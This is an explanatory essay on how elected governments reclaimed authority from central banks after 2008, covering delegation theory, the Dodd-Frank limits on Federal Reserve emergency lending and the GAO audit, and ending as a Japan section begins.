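# How elected governments rewrote central bank mandates and lending powers after crises

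## What elected governments hand to a central bank and how they can take it back

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and influences how much it costs to borrow. Appointed experts run the Federal Reserve in the United States, the Bank of Japan and the Reserve Bank of New Zealand. Voters cannot remove them, and ministers can do so only in narrow circumstances, because legislatures chose to put monetary decisions out of reach of daily politics. Since the 2008 financial crisis, elected governments in these countries have tried to take back some of that power. Their attempts are an unusually clear record of politicians reclaiming authority from experts, which means moving a decision back to elected officials, in law or in practice. The record may also help governments that hand public functions to AI systems and later want them back, though it is hard to say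 how much of it applies to AI.

### What a central bank does

A central bank's routine task is to set a short-term interest rate. Commercial banks hold accounts at the central bank, and the rate on those accounts anchors the rates they charge one another, households and firms. When inflation rises, the central bank raises its rate. Borrowing then costs more, spending slows, firms find it harder to raise prices, and some people lose their jobs. A commitment to stable prices will therefore be highly unpopular at times, according to Money and Banking's *A primer on central bank independence* (2015).

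Interest rates cannot fall far below zero, because savers would switch to cash. A central bank that has reached that floor can create money and buy bonds with it, which raises bond prices and lowers long-term interest rates. For example, a perpetual bond that pays 3 a year yields 3 percent at a price of 100, but only 2.5 percent at 120. These asset purchases also make it cheaper for the government to borrow, and if the central bank buys private debt, it favours some borrowers over others. Such effects bring the central bank close to decisions about taxing and spending, which legislatures normally keep for themselves.

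Governments also give central banks the job of stopping bank panics. A bank promises depositors their money on demand while most of that money is tied up in loans that run for years, so even a healthy bank can fail if everyone asks at once. The central bank can stop the run by acting as lender of last resort, because it can create money without limit. Money and Banking's primer notes that the need to contain panics was the original reason for founding the Federal Reserve. The classic rule for this lending comes from Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist, and Paul Tucker (2018) restates it in *Unelected Power*: lend early and freely, to sound firms, against good collateral, at a rate above the normal market rate. The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows for certain during a panic which firms are merely short of cash and which are bankrupt, and a loan to a bankrupt firm can turn into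 a gift of public money.

### Goals and instruments

"Independence" covers two freedoms, and much of the argument over central banks comes from confusing them. The standard distinction comes from Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994). A central bank has goal independence when it can choose its own aims, such as putting steady output ahead of stable prices. It has instrument independence when it can choose the means of pursuing its aims, above all the interest rate. A central bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither.

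By this test, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand of the early 1990s had full instrument independence but no goal independence, since a contract with the government fixed its target. The Federal Reserve had both because its mandate was so vague. Debelle and Fischer thought the New Zealand arrangement was closer to right. They believed an isolated central bank was likely to grow too conservative, fighting inflation while neglecting lost output, so elected officials should set a clear goal and hold the bank to it.

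A government that rewrites a central bank's goal but leaves interest rate decisions to the bank may therefore be following the advice of two of the best-known writers on central bank independence, rather than attacking that independence.

The line between goals and instruments is not perfectly clear. In an example from Debelle and Fischer, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, knew in 1991 that inflation was rising. It could have raised short-term rates to about 15 percent and stopped some of the inflation, with a large loss of output, but it chose to move more slowly. That was formally a choice of instrument, yet it settled how much unemployment Germans would bear for lower inflation, which is a highly political question. Unless the mandate specifies how fast inflation must return to target, a central bank that controls the instrument also decides part of the goal.

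### The case for delegation

The usual argument against letting elected officials set interest rates is that they would be tempted to use them for political gain before elections. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives a more interesting argument, which does not depend on politicians being selfish. The two economists later won the Nobel Prize (2004) for this work.

Their simplest example is a flood plain. Suppose a government wants nobody to build there and announces that it will never pay for dams. People who believed the announcement would stay away. But everyone can see that once houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So people build houses, and the army engineers then build the dams. The government does what is best given the situation at every step, but the result is worse than if a law had prohibited the houses. Economists call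 this time inconsistency, which means that the best plan today stops being the best choice once other people have acted on it.

Monetary policy has the same structure. Let π be inflation, measured from the rate that society would like best, and πᵉ the inflation that people expect. Let y be output and y* its normal level. The policymaker wants to keep this loss small:

Loss = π² + λ(y − y* − k)²

Here k is how far above normal the policymaker would like output to be, and λ is the weight on output relative to inflation. Output responds only to inflation that people did not foresee:

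y = y* + a(π − πᵉ)

Workers and firms agree wages in advance. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more. The parameter *a* measures the strength of this effect. Wanting extra output can be reasonable. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, point out that taxes and unemployment benefits can hold employment below its efficient level, so a policymaker who shares the public's preferences will have *k* above zero.

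Now substitute the output equation into the loss. The policymaker takes expectations as given and chooses π, so the derivative with respect to π must be zero:

π + λa[a(π − πᵉ) − k] = 0

People understand this and work out in advance what the policymaker will do. Expected inflation therefore equals actual inflation, the surprise term vanishes, and what remains is

π = πᵉ = λak, with y = y*.

With λ = 0.5, a = 1 and k = 2, if people expected zero inflation, the policymaker's best choice would be inflation of about 0.67 percent. That would raise output by the same amount and cut the loss from 2 to about 1.33. But people who anticipate this choice will not expect zero. If they expect 0.67 percent, the best choice rises to 0.89 percent. Expected and actual inflation keep rising until both reach 1 percent, where the harm from slightly more surprise inflation would equal the benefit. Output is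 then back at its normal level and the loss is 3. A binding promise of zero inflation would have produced the same output with a loss of 2.

Kydland and Prescott concluded in their title that a rule should bind the policymaker. This does not by itself justify an independent central bank because, as Debelle and Fischer observe, a fixed rule needs only a technical office to carry it out. Rogoff (1985) made the case for delegation in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposing to hand the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. If a central banker with λ = 0.1 takes charge of the same economy, inflation settles at 0.1 × 1 × 2, or 0.2 percent, and output is still normal. Measured with society's own weight of 0.5, the loss drops from 3 to 2.04.

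The drawback of a conservative central banker appears when the economy suffers a shock. Suppose a jump in oil prices, unforeseen when wages were set, knocks 3 percent off output. In this model, the fall that remains after the central bank responds is the shock divided by (1 + λa²). With λ = 0.5, output ends up 2 percent below normal. With λ = 0.1, it ends up 2.7 percent below, because the conservative banker accepts less inflation to limit the fall. Rogoff concluded that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, rather than caring about inflation alone.

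Later economists found ways to keep the low inflation without this drawback by giving the elected government a role again. Debelle and Fischer summarise a proposal by Susanne Lohmann that lets the government overrule the central banker, but only at some harm to itself. In equilibrium the government never does so, but the threat makes the banker respond more vigorously to large shocks. Carl Walsh, and separately Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, designed contracts that cut the central banker's pay as inflation rises. Lars Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* reaches the same result with an assigned target. In the example above, a banker with society's own λ of 0.5 and a target one point below the desired rate would deliver the desired rate and still cushion shocks in full, provided that shocks to output do not persist. In the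 better versions of the theory, elected officials set the goal, and in one they can also overrule the banker, so the theory never recommended complete separation from politics.

Barro and Gordon themselves noticed that a policymaker can have reason to keep a promise of zero inflation without delegation. If people expect zero inflation until the policymaker breaks the promise, and the higher rate ever after, then breaking it brings a gain of 0.67 once and a loss of 1 in every later period. With these numbers, a policymaker who values next year at more than 40 percent of this year will keep the promise. Most people with a secure job value next year that highly, but perhaps fewer ministers who expect to lose an election do.

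The evidence at the time was also mixed. Debelle and Fischer calculated that in the disinflation of the early 1980s, the United States lost output worth about 1.8 percent of GDP for each percentage point fall in inflation, while Germany, which had the most trusted central bank in the world, lost about 3.6 percent. Germany's loss should have been smaller, because people believe a trusted central bank when it announces lower inflation, and Debelle and Fischer had no satisfactory explanation. This did not slow the fashion for independence, which Debelle, in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, remembered as "all the rage" in 1994.

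### The democratic objection

Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, takes the case for delegation seriously but still thinks that unelected officials hold too much power. In a democracy, citizens can vote out a government that fails without losing faith in the system of government. Because they cannot vote out central bankers, Tucker worries that they may come to resent the system itself if those officials preside over a disaster.

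In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay in The Regulatory Review drawn from his book, Tucker argues that expertise alone does not justify letting experts decide, because they could publish their advice and leave the decision to a politician. The only good reason, he argues, is the commitment problem set out above. But commitment problems occur throughout government, including in taxation, so that reason alone would justify delegating too much. He therefore adds conditions. The public must already broadly agree on the purpose, the legislature must set an objective clear enough for people to monitor, and the experts must not make large choices about who gains and who loses.

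Price stability passes these tests fairly easily, since hardly anyone advocates high and volatile inflation. Emergency lending and asset purchases pass less easily, because both can favor some firms or sectors over others. Tucker would bar central banks from supporting fundamentally bankrupt firms and from steering credit. He also wants legislatures to decide in advance what happens when a central bank reaches the limits of its powers in a crisis. For instance, elected politicians could temporarily extend those powers. He concedes that this is a big challenge for the Federal Reserve, since there is an American tradition of not settling such things in advance.

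Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, went further in an exchange with Tucker in 2017. He wrote that the old argument for independence assumed governments are tempted to create too much inflation, whereas the dominant problem had become too little. Central banks had also moved into more political matters, such as the allocation of credit and cooperation with fiscal policy. He suggested that independence in its existing form might no longer be justifiable. Tucker replied that elected politicians would have struggled to supply the stimulus that economies needed after 2008, because low rates anger voters with savings and investors would have suspected a plan to inflate away the public debt. He also objected on constitutional grounds that an executive able to print money can tax people through inflation without the legislature's approval.

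The first half of Summers's case became less convincing when inflation returned across rich countries in 2021. The second half still holds because it did not depend on the inflation rate. A central bank that buys trillions in bonds and lends to firms outside banking is doing more than the model with λ and k describes.

### Where the three countries stood before 2008

In the United States, the Federal Reserve operated under loose statutes and strong customs. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932 during the Depression, allowed emergency loans to individuals, partnerships and corporations in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The loans needed the votes of five members of the Federal Reserve Board but no outside approval. Congress narrowed this power in 2010. From 1942 the Federal Reserve held down government bond yields so that the Treasury could finance the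 war cheaply, and the Treasury wanted this to continue in peacetime. An accord between the two institutions in March 1951 ended the practice and gave the Federal Reserve freedom over interest rates without legislation. In 1977 Congress set goals of maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, usually called the dual mandate, but did not quantify or rank them. The president nominates the Board's members, the Senate confirms them, and the president may remove them only "for cause".

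New Zealand, by contrast, made its mandate extremely precise. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989 gave monetary policy one goal, stable prices, and required the finance minister and the governor to publish a specific target in a Policy Targets Agreement, which allowed for supply shocks. The governor alone then set policy, was accountable for the result, and could be dismissed for poor performance. The Act also let the government substitute a different economic objective for up to twelve months, but only by a formal public order. This is quite close to Lohmann's proposal, since using the power would embarrass the government. The Act had no employment goal for almost three decades. After the 2017 election, a new government set out to add one.

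Japan's arrangement was newer and more ambiguous. A wartime law of 1942 had required the Bank of Japan to operate exclusively for the objectives of the nation. The *Bank of Japan Act* (1997, English text from Japanese Law Translation) replaced it. Article 2 makes price stability the aim but sets no numerical target. Under Article 3, the Bank's autonomy in monetary policy "must be respected". Article 4 requires the Bank to keep in close contact with the government so that monetary policy and the basic stance of the government's economic policy are "mutually compatible", but the Act does not specify what happens if they are not. Article 19 lets ministers or their delegates attend policy meetings, submit proposals and ask for a vote to be postponed to the next meeting, but the nine-member Policy Board votes on whether to grant the delay. The Cabinet appoints the Board's members for five-year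 terms with the consent of both houses of parliament (the Diet). It cannot dismiss them over policy, only for bankruptcy, a criminal sentence, punishment under the Act itself, or an incapacity that the Board has found.

### Five kinds of authority

"Taking back control" of a central bank can therefore mean quite different things. Five kinds of authority can move between elected officials and experts, and a government may gain one while leaving the others untouched:

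1. Setting the goal. Elected officials choose what the central bank aims at, or put a number on an aim that the law had left open. New Zealand's override power belongs here, since it let the government replace the objective for a time.
2. Limiting the tools. The legislature rules in advance that the central bank may not make certain loans or buy certain assets, whoever is in charge and whatever the emergency.
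3. Approving or vetoing single uses. A minister must consent to a particular action, or may stop it. Japan's right to request a delay is a weak relative, since the Board can refuse.
4. Choosing and dismissing people. The government leaves the law alone and changes who applies it.
5. Demanding information. Officials must publish minutes, testify or submit to audits. They lose no decision, but they have to defend each one.

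In an early study of 17 industrial countries, Debelle and Fischer found that inflation was lower where the law named monetary stability as a goal and where the central bank controlled its own instruments. They found no significant link between inflation and the rules on appointments. These results are only suggestive because the sample is small and the measures, which came from statutes, don't capture political pressure such as a president berating a central banker in public or looking for a cause to fire one.

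Tucker argues that a specific objective leaves new appointees little room to change course, while a vague one lets politicians make policy through appointments. On that reasoning, an American president stood to gain far more from filling seats at the Federal Reserve, whose goals are unranked, than a New Zealand finance minister could gain from picking a governor already bound to a published numerical target.

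## How Congress limited Federal Reserve emergency lending, 2008 to 2010

After the 2008 crisis, Congress changed the Federal Reserve's tools but not its goals. In July 2010, it used section 1101 of the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act to rewrite section 13(3), the emergency lending power that the Federal Reserve had used to rescue several large financial firms. The act also ordered an audit of the crisis loans and required the Federal Reserve to name the borrowers.

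### The loans of 2008

Section 13(3) began as a compromise. The lawyer Arthur Long recounts in *Revised Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act* that in 1932 the Speaker of the House wanted a government corporation to lend to anyone who needed money. President Hoover vetoed that bill, and Senator Carter Glass proposed a narrower lending power for the Federal Reserve instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, the Federal Reserve made only 123 loans to businesses between 1932 and 1936, worth $1.5 million in total, and lent nothing more to firms outside banking until 2008. Congress widened the power in 1991 by dropping the rule that borrowers had to offer the kinds of collateral that banks used for ordinary loans. Dodd sponsored the change so that securities firms could borrow in a repeat of the 1987 stock market crash.

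The Federal Reserve's August 2008 copy of the statute sets out the few conditions for emergency lending in one paragraph. Besides the five votes and the "unusual and exigent circumstances", the law required the borrower to have collateral that satisfied the lending Reserve Bank (one of twelve regional banks that carry out the system's lending) and to be unable to get adequate credit elsewhere.

The first firm to need help was Bear Stearns, an investment bank. On 14 March 2008 the Federal Reserve lent $13 billion to a subsidiary of JPMorgan Chase, which passed the money on to Bear Stearns. This kept the firm operating over a weekend while JPMorgan agreed to take it over. But JPMorgan did not want about $30 billion of Bear Stearns's mortgage-related assets, and section 13(3) allowed the Federal Reserve only to lend, not to buy. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York therefore created a company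 called Maiden Lane and lent it $29 billion to buy the assets. JPMorgan supplied the remaining $1 billion or so and agreed to take the first losses. Although this was legally a loan against collateral, the Federal Reserve had in effect taken on the assets and most of the risk that they would fall in value.

Six months later Lehman Brothers, a similar firm, was failing, and the Federal Reserve declined to support a takeover by Barclays, a British bank. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, later testified that Lehman lacked adequate collateral. The Congressional Research Service notes that collateral was also a worry in some of the other rescues, so this explanation does not fully account for the difference. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*, officials had also reasoned that markets had had months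 to prepare for Lehman's failure. That reasoning proved wrong when a money market fund that held Lehman's debt could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors then pulled their money out of other funds, including funds that held no Lehman debt.

On 16 September, the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve gave American International Group (AIG), a very large insurer, an $85 billion credit line. The terms were harsh, as AIG paid 8.5 percentage points above the rate at which banks lent to one another and gave the government a 79.9 percent stake. AIG pledged its assets in general, rather than specific securities that the Federal Reserve could sell if AIG defaulted. In November the Federal Reserve restructured the rescue and promised to buy up to $52.5 billion of troubled assets through two more companies, Maiden Lane II and III. It also helped guarantee pools of assets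 at Citigroup and Bank of America, though it never paid out on either guarantee and the Bank of America agreement was never finalized.

Most of the money went into programmes open to a whole class of borrowers. Commercial paper is short-term debt that companies sell to pay for expenses such as wages, and money market funds were among its main buyers. When investors withdrew their money from the funds after Lehman failed, companies could no longer be sure of selling new paper as the old came due. In October the Federal Reserve began lending to a special company that bought three-month paper directly from issuers, and 120 participants used the programme. Another programme, for asset-backed securities, made three- or five-year loans to investors who bought bonds backed by consumer and business loans. The Treasury thought it might reach $1 trillion, but it never exceeded about $48 billion.

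The table gives peak amounts from *Federal Reserve System* (2011), the audit that Congress ordered from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

| Lending under section 13(3) | Who could use it | Peak, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge loan, March 2008 | Bear Stearns, through JPMorgan | 13 |
| Maiden Lane | Bear Stearns's assets only | 29 |
| AIG credit line | AIG only | 72 |
| Maiden Lane II and III | AIG-related assets only | 20 and 24 |
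| Loans to securities affiliates | Affiliates of four dealers | 41 |
| Overnight loans to dealers | All primary dealers | 130 |
| Loans to buy paper from money market funds | Banks and their affiliates | 152 |
| Commercial paper programme | Eligible issuers | 348 |
| Asset-backed securities programme | Eligible investors | 48 |

Primary dealers are the securities firms that trade directly with the Federal Reserve. The peaks fell on different days, so adding them does not give the total for any one date. According to the Congressional Research Service, combined lending under section 13(3) peaked at $710 billion in November 2008. GAO's total of more than $1 trillion is larger because it includes loans auctioned to ordinary banks and currency swaps with foreign central banks, both of which the Federal Reserve made under other powers.

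Borrowers repaid everything, and the Federal Reserve earned more than $30 billion, over half of it from the AIG rescue. These results do not prove that the risk was small when the Federal Reserve took it, because a rescue that calms markets also raises the value of the collateral behind the loans. The Congressional Research Service found no clear evidence that any of the four rescued firms was insolvent, but nobody could value their assets reliably during the panic.

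### The pressure on Congress and the bargain that followed

Brookings (2016) describes politicians on the left and the right as angry that trillions of dollars had gone out through programmes beyond congressional oversight. The complaint was partly about fairness, because shareholders in Bear Stearns and AIG lost heavily while creditors got all their money back, including those who had bought riskier debt on the understanding that they would be among the first to lose. It was also about incentives, since lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to avoid reckless firms. The Federal Reserve had not supervised Bear Stearns or AIG (Congressional Research Service, *Financial Turmoil*, 2010), so it had used public money to contain the failure of firms whose risks it had no general authority to control.

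Secrecy made the anger worse. The Federal Reserve published totals but withheld the names of most borrowers, arguing that depositors and lenders would run from any bank they saw borrowing in an emergency. The concern was real, because a lending programme does little good if firms are afraid to use it, but withholding the names also kept voters from finding out who had received the money. Bloomberg News sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act in November 2008. A federal judge ruled for Bloomberg in August 2009, and an appeals court agreed in March 2010, while the Dodd-Frank bill was before the Senate. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. In a later report, which The Black Vault reposted as *Secret Fed Loans Gave Banks 13 Billion Undisclosed to Congress*, Bloomberg wrote that the Federal Reserve and the big banks had fought disclosure for more than two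 years. Bloomberg also calculated that banks had needed $1.2 trillion on a single day, 5 December 2008.

Congress had already taken two small steps. The October 2008 law that set up the Treasury's $700 billion bailout fund required the Federal Reserve to explain each emergency loan to the responsible congressional committees within seven days. In 2009 Congress let GAO audit emergency help to individual companies. GAO still could not audit the market-wide programmes, nor could it audit monetary policy, which Congress had exempted in 1978.

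Ron Paul, a libertarian Republican who wanted to abolish the Federal Reserve, and Alan Grayson, a left-wing Democrat, proposed removing most of these exemptions. Mel Watt, a Democrat from North Carolina, proposed a narrower version that, according to U.S. Congress documents, would have opened the Federal Reserve's "liquidity facilities" to audit. The House Financial Services Committee chose the Paul and Grayson version by 43 votes to 26 in November 2009, and the full House passed it in December as part of its reform bill. The U.S. Senate's *Federal Reserve Accountability Act of 2009* (2009) would again have limited audits to emergency credit. By the end of the year, both chambers had proposals for more auditing, and the main disagreement was over whether audits should cover interest rate decisions.

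Supporters of a broad audit said they wanted information, not control over interest rates. The Federal Reserve replied that if politicians could order an audit soon after a rate decision they objected to, the audit would put pressure on the next decision. This concern has some merit because GAO evaluates whether policies work as well as checking accounts, and members of Congress can ask it to review a decision they dislike. But the concern does not justify hiding who borrowed. By defending secrecy in both lending and rate-setting, the Federal Reserve made it easier for Paul and Grayson to win votes from people who cared mostly about the bailouts.

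Bernanke's job was also at stake. His first term as chairman ended in January 2010, and senators from both parties used his confirmation to attack the rescues. The Senate confirmed him for a second term by 70 votes to 30, the most votes against any chairman up to then. The vote showed the Federal Reserve how little goodwill it had left just as the Senate was deciding its powers.

The most drastic proposal, Dodd's first draft of November 2009, would have moved the supervision of all banks from the Federal Reserve and other regulators to a single new agency. His bill of March 2010 left the Federal Reserve supervising only the largest banking groups. The Federal Reserve objected that it could not act as lender of last resort to banks without inside knowledge of them. The presidents of the regional Reserve Banks lobbied senators hard, since most of them would have had few banks left to supervise.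 Many small banks also opposed the change because they preferred their existing supervisor. In May the Senate voted by a wide margin to restore the Federal Reserve's supervision of the smaller banks.

The dispute over audits ended in a compromise. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, made a proposal similar to Paul and Grayson's. *President Obama Is Wrong About the Fed*, an article in The Nation, reports that economists wrote in support of it, asking who had received the money and against what collateral, and that 250 organisations also backed it. The Obama administration and the Federal Reserve opposed it. Sanders narrowed the proposal to get it passed, and the draft text of his amendment provides for "a one-time audit" of loans made since 1 December 2007. The Senate adopted the amendment by 96 votes to 0 and rejected a broader version from David Vitter, a Republican, by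 62 to 37. Paul complained that Sanders had conceded too much. The final act followed the Senate version.

The rest of the bill's passage was more partisan. The House approved the final version by 237 to 192 on 30 June and the Senate by 60 to 39 on 15 July, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2010). President Obama signed the act on 21 July.

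The result was only partly a defeat for the Federal Reserve. It fought to keep the secrecy of interest rate decisions and its role in supervision, and it kept both. It resisted limits on loans to single firms much less, because it had come to dislike having to make them. Its officials had asked Congress for a legal procedure to wind down large financial firms outside banking, and Title II of the act created one, the Orderly Liquidation Authority. Bernanke later wrote, in words that the Congressional Research Service quotes, that the power to lend to firms like Bear Stearns and AIG "was no longer needed and, appropriately, was eliminated".

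### Section 1101, clause by clause

The old law let the Federal Reserve lend to "any individual, partnership, or corporation". The central change was to replace those words with "any participant in any program or facility with broad-based eligibility", as the Federal Reserve's copy of the amended section shows. Congress set no minimum number of borrowers and defined broad-based eligibility only by excluding programmes "structured to remove assets from the balance sheet of a single and specific company" and those set up to help a single and specific company avoid bankruptcy or a similar proceeding. The first exclusion was aimed at arrangements like Maiden Lane, in which the Federal Reserve had in effect bought assets by making a loan.

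The purpose of the lending must be to provide liquidity, or ready cash, to the financial system, "and not to aid a failing financial company". Congress left the Federal Reserve to write the working rules in consultation with the Treasury Secretary, and the Federal Reserve issued them in 2015.

Insolvent firms cannot borrow, but the statute's definition of insolvency is narrower than the ordinary one. It covers only firms already in bankruptcy, in resolution under Title II, or in another federal or state insolvency proceeding. A firm with assets of $90 billion and debts of $100 billion that has not entered any such proceeding is not insolvent under the statute, even though an accountant would call it insolvent. The ban on aiding failing companies might still stop the loan. The Federal Reserve may ask a borrower's chief executive to certify that the firm is not insolvent, but the certification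 adds little if the test is this easy to pass.

Collateral must be sufficient to protect taxpayers from losses, and the lending Reserve Bank must assign all of it a "lendable value", the amount it will lend against an asset. If it lends $80 against a bond worth $100, the bond can lose a fifth of its price before it is worth less than the loan. Congress did not specify how large this margin must be. It also required the Federal Reserve to end each programme "in a timely and orderly fashion", but set no deadline.

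The Treasury Secretary must approve every programme before it starts. The law sets no criteria for approval, so a Secretary can refuse for any reason. Once the Secretary has approved a programme, the Federal Reserve can lend to any eligible borrower without seeking approval for each loan. The Secretary cannot order a programme, because it still requires five votes on the Board.

Congress required the Federal Reserve to justify each emergency loan to one committee in each chamber within seven days of authorising it, and to disclose the recipients' names, the amounts, the collateral and the expected cost to taxpayers. The Federal Reserve must then send updates every 30 days, where the 2008 law had required them every 60. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* allows the chairman of the Federal Reserve to ask in writing for names, amounts and details of collateral to stay confidential,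 in which case only the chairs or senior opposition members of the two committees may see them.

Under a final clause, if a Reserve Bank loses money on a loan to a firm that later enters resolution under Title II, the Bank can claim the loss from the firm with the same priority as a debt to the Treasury.

### Testing the 2008 loans against the new law

The AIG credit line would now be unlawful. It was meant to keep a single company out of bankruptcy, so it could not count as broad-based, and it would fail for that reason even if it met the other requirements. AIG would have passed the insolvency test because it was not in any proceeding on 16 September 2008. It is less clear whether the loan would have met the collateral requirement. The Federal Reserve could have assigned a lendable value to AIG's subsidiaries, but it would have had only a day or two to do so. The Treasury supported the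 rescue, so it would have approved the loan. Maiden Lane II and III would also fail the broad-based requirement, because both took assets that were a problem only for AIG.

The help for Bear Stearns would be unlawful for similar reasons. The bridge loan formally went to a subsidiary of JPMorgan, which was healthy, but it would still be barred because the exclusion covers any programme set up to help a specific company avoid bankruptcy, whoever the borrower is. If Congress had banned only loans to failing borrowers, the Federal Reserve might have been able to route money through a sound bank in this way. The $29 billion loan to Maiden Lane removed assets from the balance sheet of a single company, so it would be unlawful even if Bear Stearns had been healthy.

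The 2008 commercial paper programme would probably be lawful under the 2010 limits. It was open to any eligible issuer and addressed a run on a market rather than trouble at one firm. The most likely objection is that the Federal Reserve lent to a company it had created, which then bought the paper, much as Maiden Lane had bought mortgage assets. But Congress banned that technique only for relieving a single company, so the Federal Reserve can still use it to support a whole market. Some of the paper was unsecured, so the Federal Reserve would have to show that fees and limits on quality were enough to protect taxpayers. It would also need the Treasury Secretary's approval. The Federal Reserve revived the programme in March 2020 with Treasury approval.

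The hardest case got little attention in 2010. From September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent up to $41 billion to securities affiliates of four primary dealers, on terms similar to those of its programme for all dealers. Four firms are not "a single and specific company", so the statute's exclusions do not clearly apply. But it is hard to call a programme for four selected groups broad-based in any normal sense. If the Treasury Secretary agreed, the Federal Reserve could have tried to use this gap, at least until rules closed it.

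Experts disagreed about whether Congress had made the financial system safer. Walker (2016), in *Emergency Tools to Contain a Financial Crisis*, argues that the Bear Stearns and AIG loans prevented the system's collapse and that the next crisis will be more dangerous without such loans. He would allow a loan to a single firm if it met Bagehot's conditions. This is a fair point in theory, since Bagehot's rule requires a sound borrower but doesn't require that others be borrowing too. Timothy Geithner, Treasury Secretary when the act passed, thought its biggest problem was that it left too little emergency authority. Sheila Bair, who ran the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, thought the limits on the Federal Reserve should if anything be tighter.

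The disagreement depends largely on whether Title II works. If officials can close a firm like AIG over a weekend without starting a run elsewhere, the Federal Reserve does not need to save it. Nobody could test this in 2010. Long points out that the law initially caps the money available for such a closure at 10 percent of the failing firm's total assets, and that the safeguards depend on officials foreseeing what kind of crisis will come.

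### The audit and the borrowers' names

Sanders's amendment led to section 1109 of the *Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*. The section gave GAO a year to audit the loans made between 1 December 2007 and 21 July 2010. Congress asked GAO to examine accounting, collateral, contractors and conflicts of interest, and whether any programme had unfairly favoured some firms over other eligible firms.

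In July 2011, GAO reported no losses on the programmes that had closed, and the New York Reserve Bank expected none on the loans still outstanding. Outside audits had found no significant problems in the accounts. GAO criticised how the Federal Reserve had made decisions. The Reserve Banks had awarded 103 contracts worth $659.4 million to outside firms, and had awarded eight of the ten largest without competition, mostly because there was no time. Staff rules at the New York Reserve Bank did not specifically ban investments in some of the firms it was rescuing. Nobody had tracked how much the Federal Reserve could lose across all its emergency programmes if the economy got much worse.

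GAO examined favouritism and found that eligible borrowers generally got the same terms. But the Federal Reserve had not fully documented why it lent to the affiliates of a few dealers. It also let one firm keep selling commercial paper to the programme after a rule change that probably made the firm ineligible, and it kept no record of the consultation that staff said had taken place. GAO made seven recommendations, and the Federal Reserve agreed to "strongly consider" how to respond.

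These findings did not support the worst suspicions about the bailouts, but they showed that auditors could examine emergency lending in detail without harming monetary policy. That weakened the case for keeping the market-wide programmes closed to auditors. GAO's separate audit of Reserve Bank governance found that some directors had ties to firms that borrowed in the crisis. GAO concluded that these ties could create the appearance of a conflict of interest even where none existed.

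On 1 December 2010, the deadline in the act, the Federal Reserve (2010) published borrowers' names and details of more than 21,000 transactions, before the audit came out. For later emergency programmes, it must release the borrowers' names and terms a year after the programme ends. The delay is a compromise between informing the public and letting firms borrow without setting off a run. It may not fully work, because firms now know that their names will eventually be published. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could discourage borrowing in a future crisis, though the borrowers of 2008 had little such worry because they expected secrecy.

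The act also gave GAO continuing authority to review emergency lending programmes, but did not extend that authority to the rest of the Federal Reserve. After a House hearing on the audit, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, stressed that GAO's powers still had limits. Paul, who chaired the hearing, had already introduced another bill for a full audit.

### Who ended up with the power

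The Federal Reserve lost its power to rescue individual firms, and it could no longer start an emergency programme alone. Responsibility for writing and enforcing consumer protection rules also moved from the Federal Reserve to a new bureau. In return, as the Congressional Research Service explains, it gained authority over large financial firms outside banking if a new council of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, judged them important to the whole system. A future AIG could therefore be under its supervision long before it needed help. The Federal Reserve also gained powers over important payment and clearing systems. These changes gave it more ways to keep firms from needing a rescue, and arguably more authority overall.

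Congress left the Federal Reserve's core function, monetary policy, almost untouched. It did not change the dual mandate, and it kept interest rate decisions exempt from audit. GAO reviewed the $1.25 trillion of mortgage-backed securities that the Federal Reserve had bought in 2009 and 2010 to support the economy, but only once, and it examined only how the Federal Reserve had managed the purchases. In *The Myth of Independence*, Sarah Binder and Mark Spindel place such reforms in a recurring cycle of crisis, blame and new law, but after this crisis the blame did not lead Congress to restrict interest rate decisions.

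Congress gave most of the power it took from the Federal Reserve to the executive branch. The Treasury Secretary, whom the president appoints and can dismiss, gained a veto over emergency programmes. Members of Congress got reports, an audit and, after a delay, the names of borrowers. They can question officials about a programme, but they need a new law to stop it.

Dodd-Frank left approval of the Federal Reserve's emergency lending programmes to the Treasury Secretary rather than Congress. This was practical, since the Federal Reserve had to decide on the AIG loan within hours and Congress rarely votes that fast. But Congress accepted the risk of delay elsewhere in the same act. The FDIC had guaranteed new bank debt on a large scale in 2008, and Walker points out that under Dodd-Frank it needs a joint resolution of Congress before it can do so again. How strictly the clause limits Federal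 Reserve lending therefore depends on who is Treasury Secretary, and a Secretary facing a market panic will usually have more reason to approve a programme than to block it.

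## How Japan's government obtained a 2 percent inflation target, 2012 to 2024

Unlike Congress, which passed a law to limit the Federal Reserve, Japan's government only had to threaten legislation to get its central bank to adopt an inflation target. In December 2012 Shinzo Abe, who was about to become prime minister, said he would consider revising the Bank of Japan Act if the Bank did not adopt a 2 percent target. Thirty days later the Bank adopted the target and announced it in a Joint Statement with the government, which left the Act unchanged. The Bank's bond purchases hardly changed until April 2013, by which time Abe had replaced the governor and both deputy governors.

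### Falling prices and the 1 percent goal

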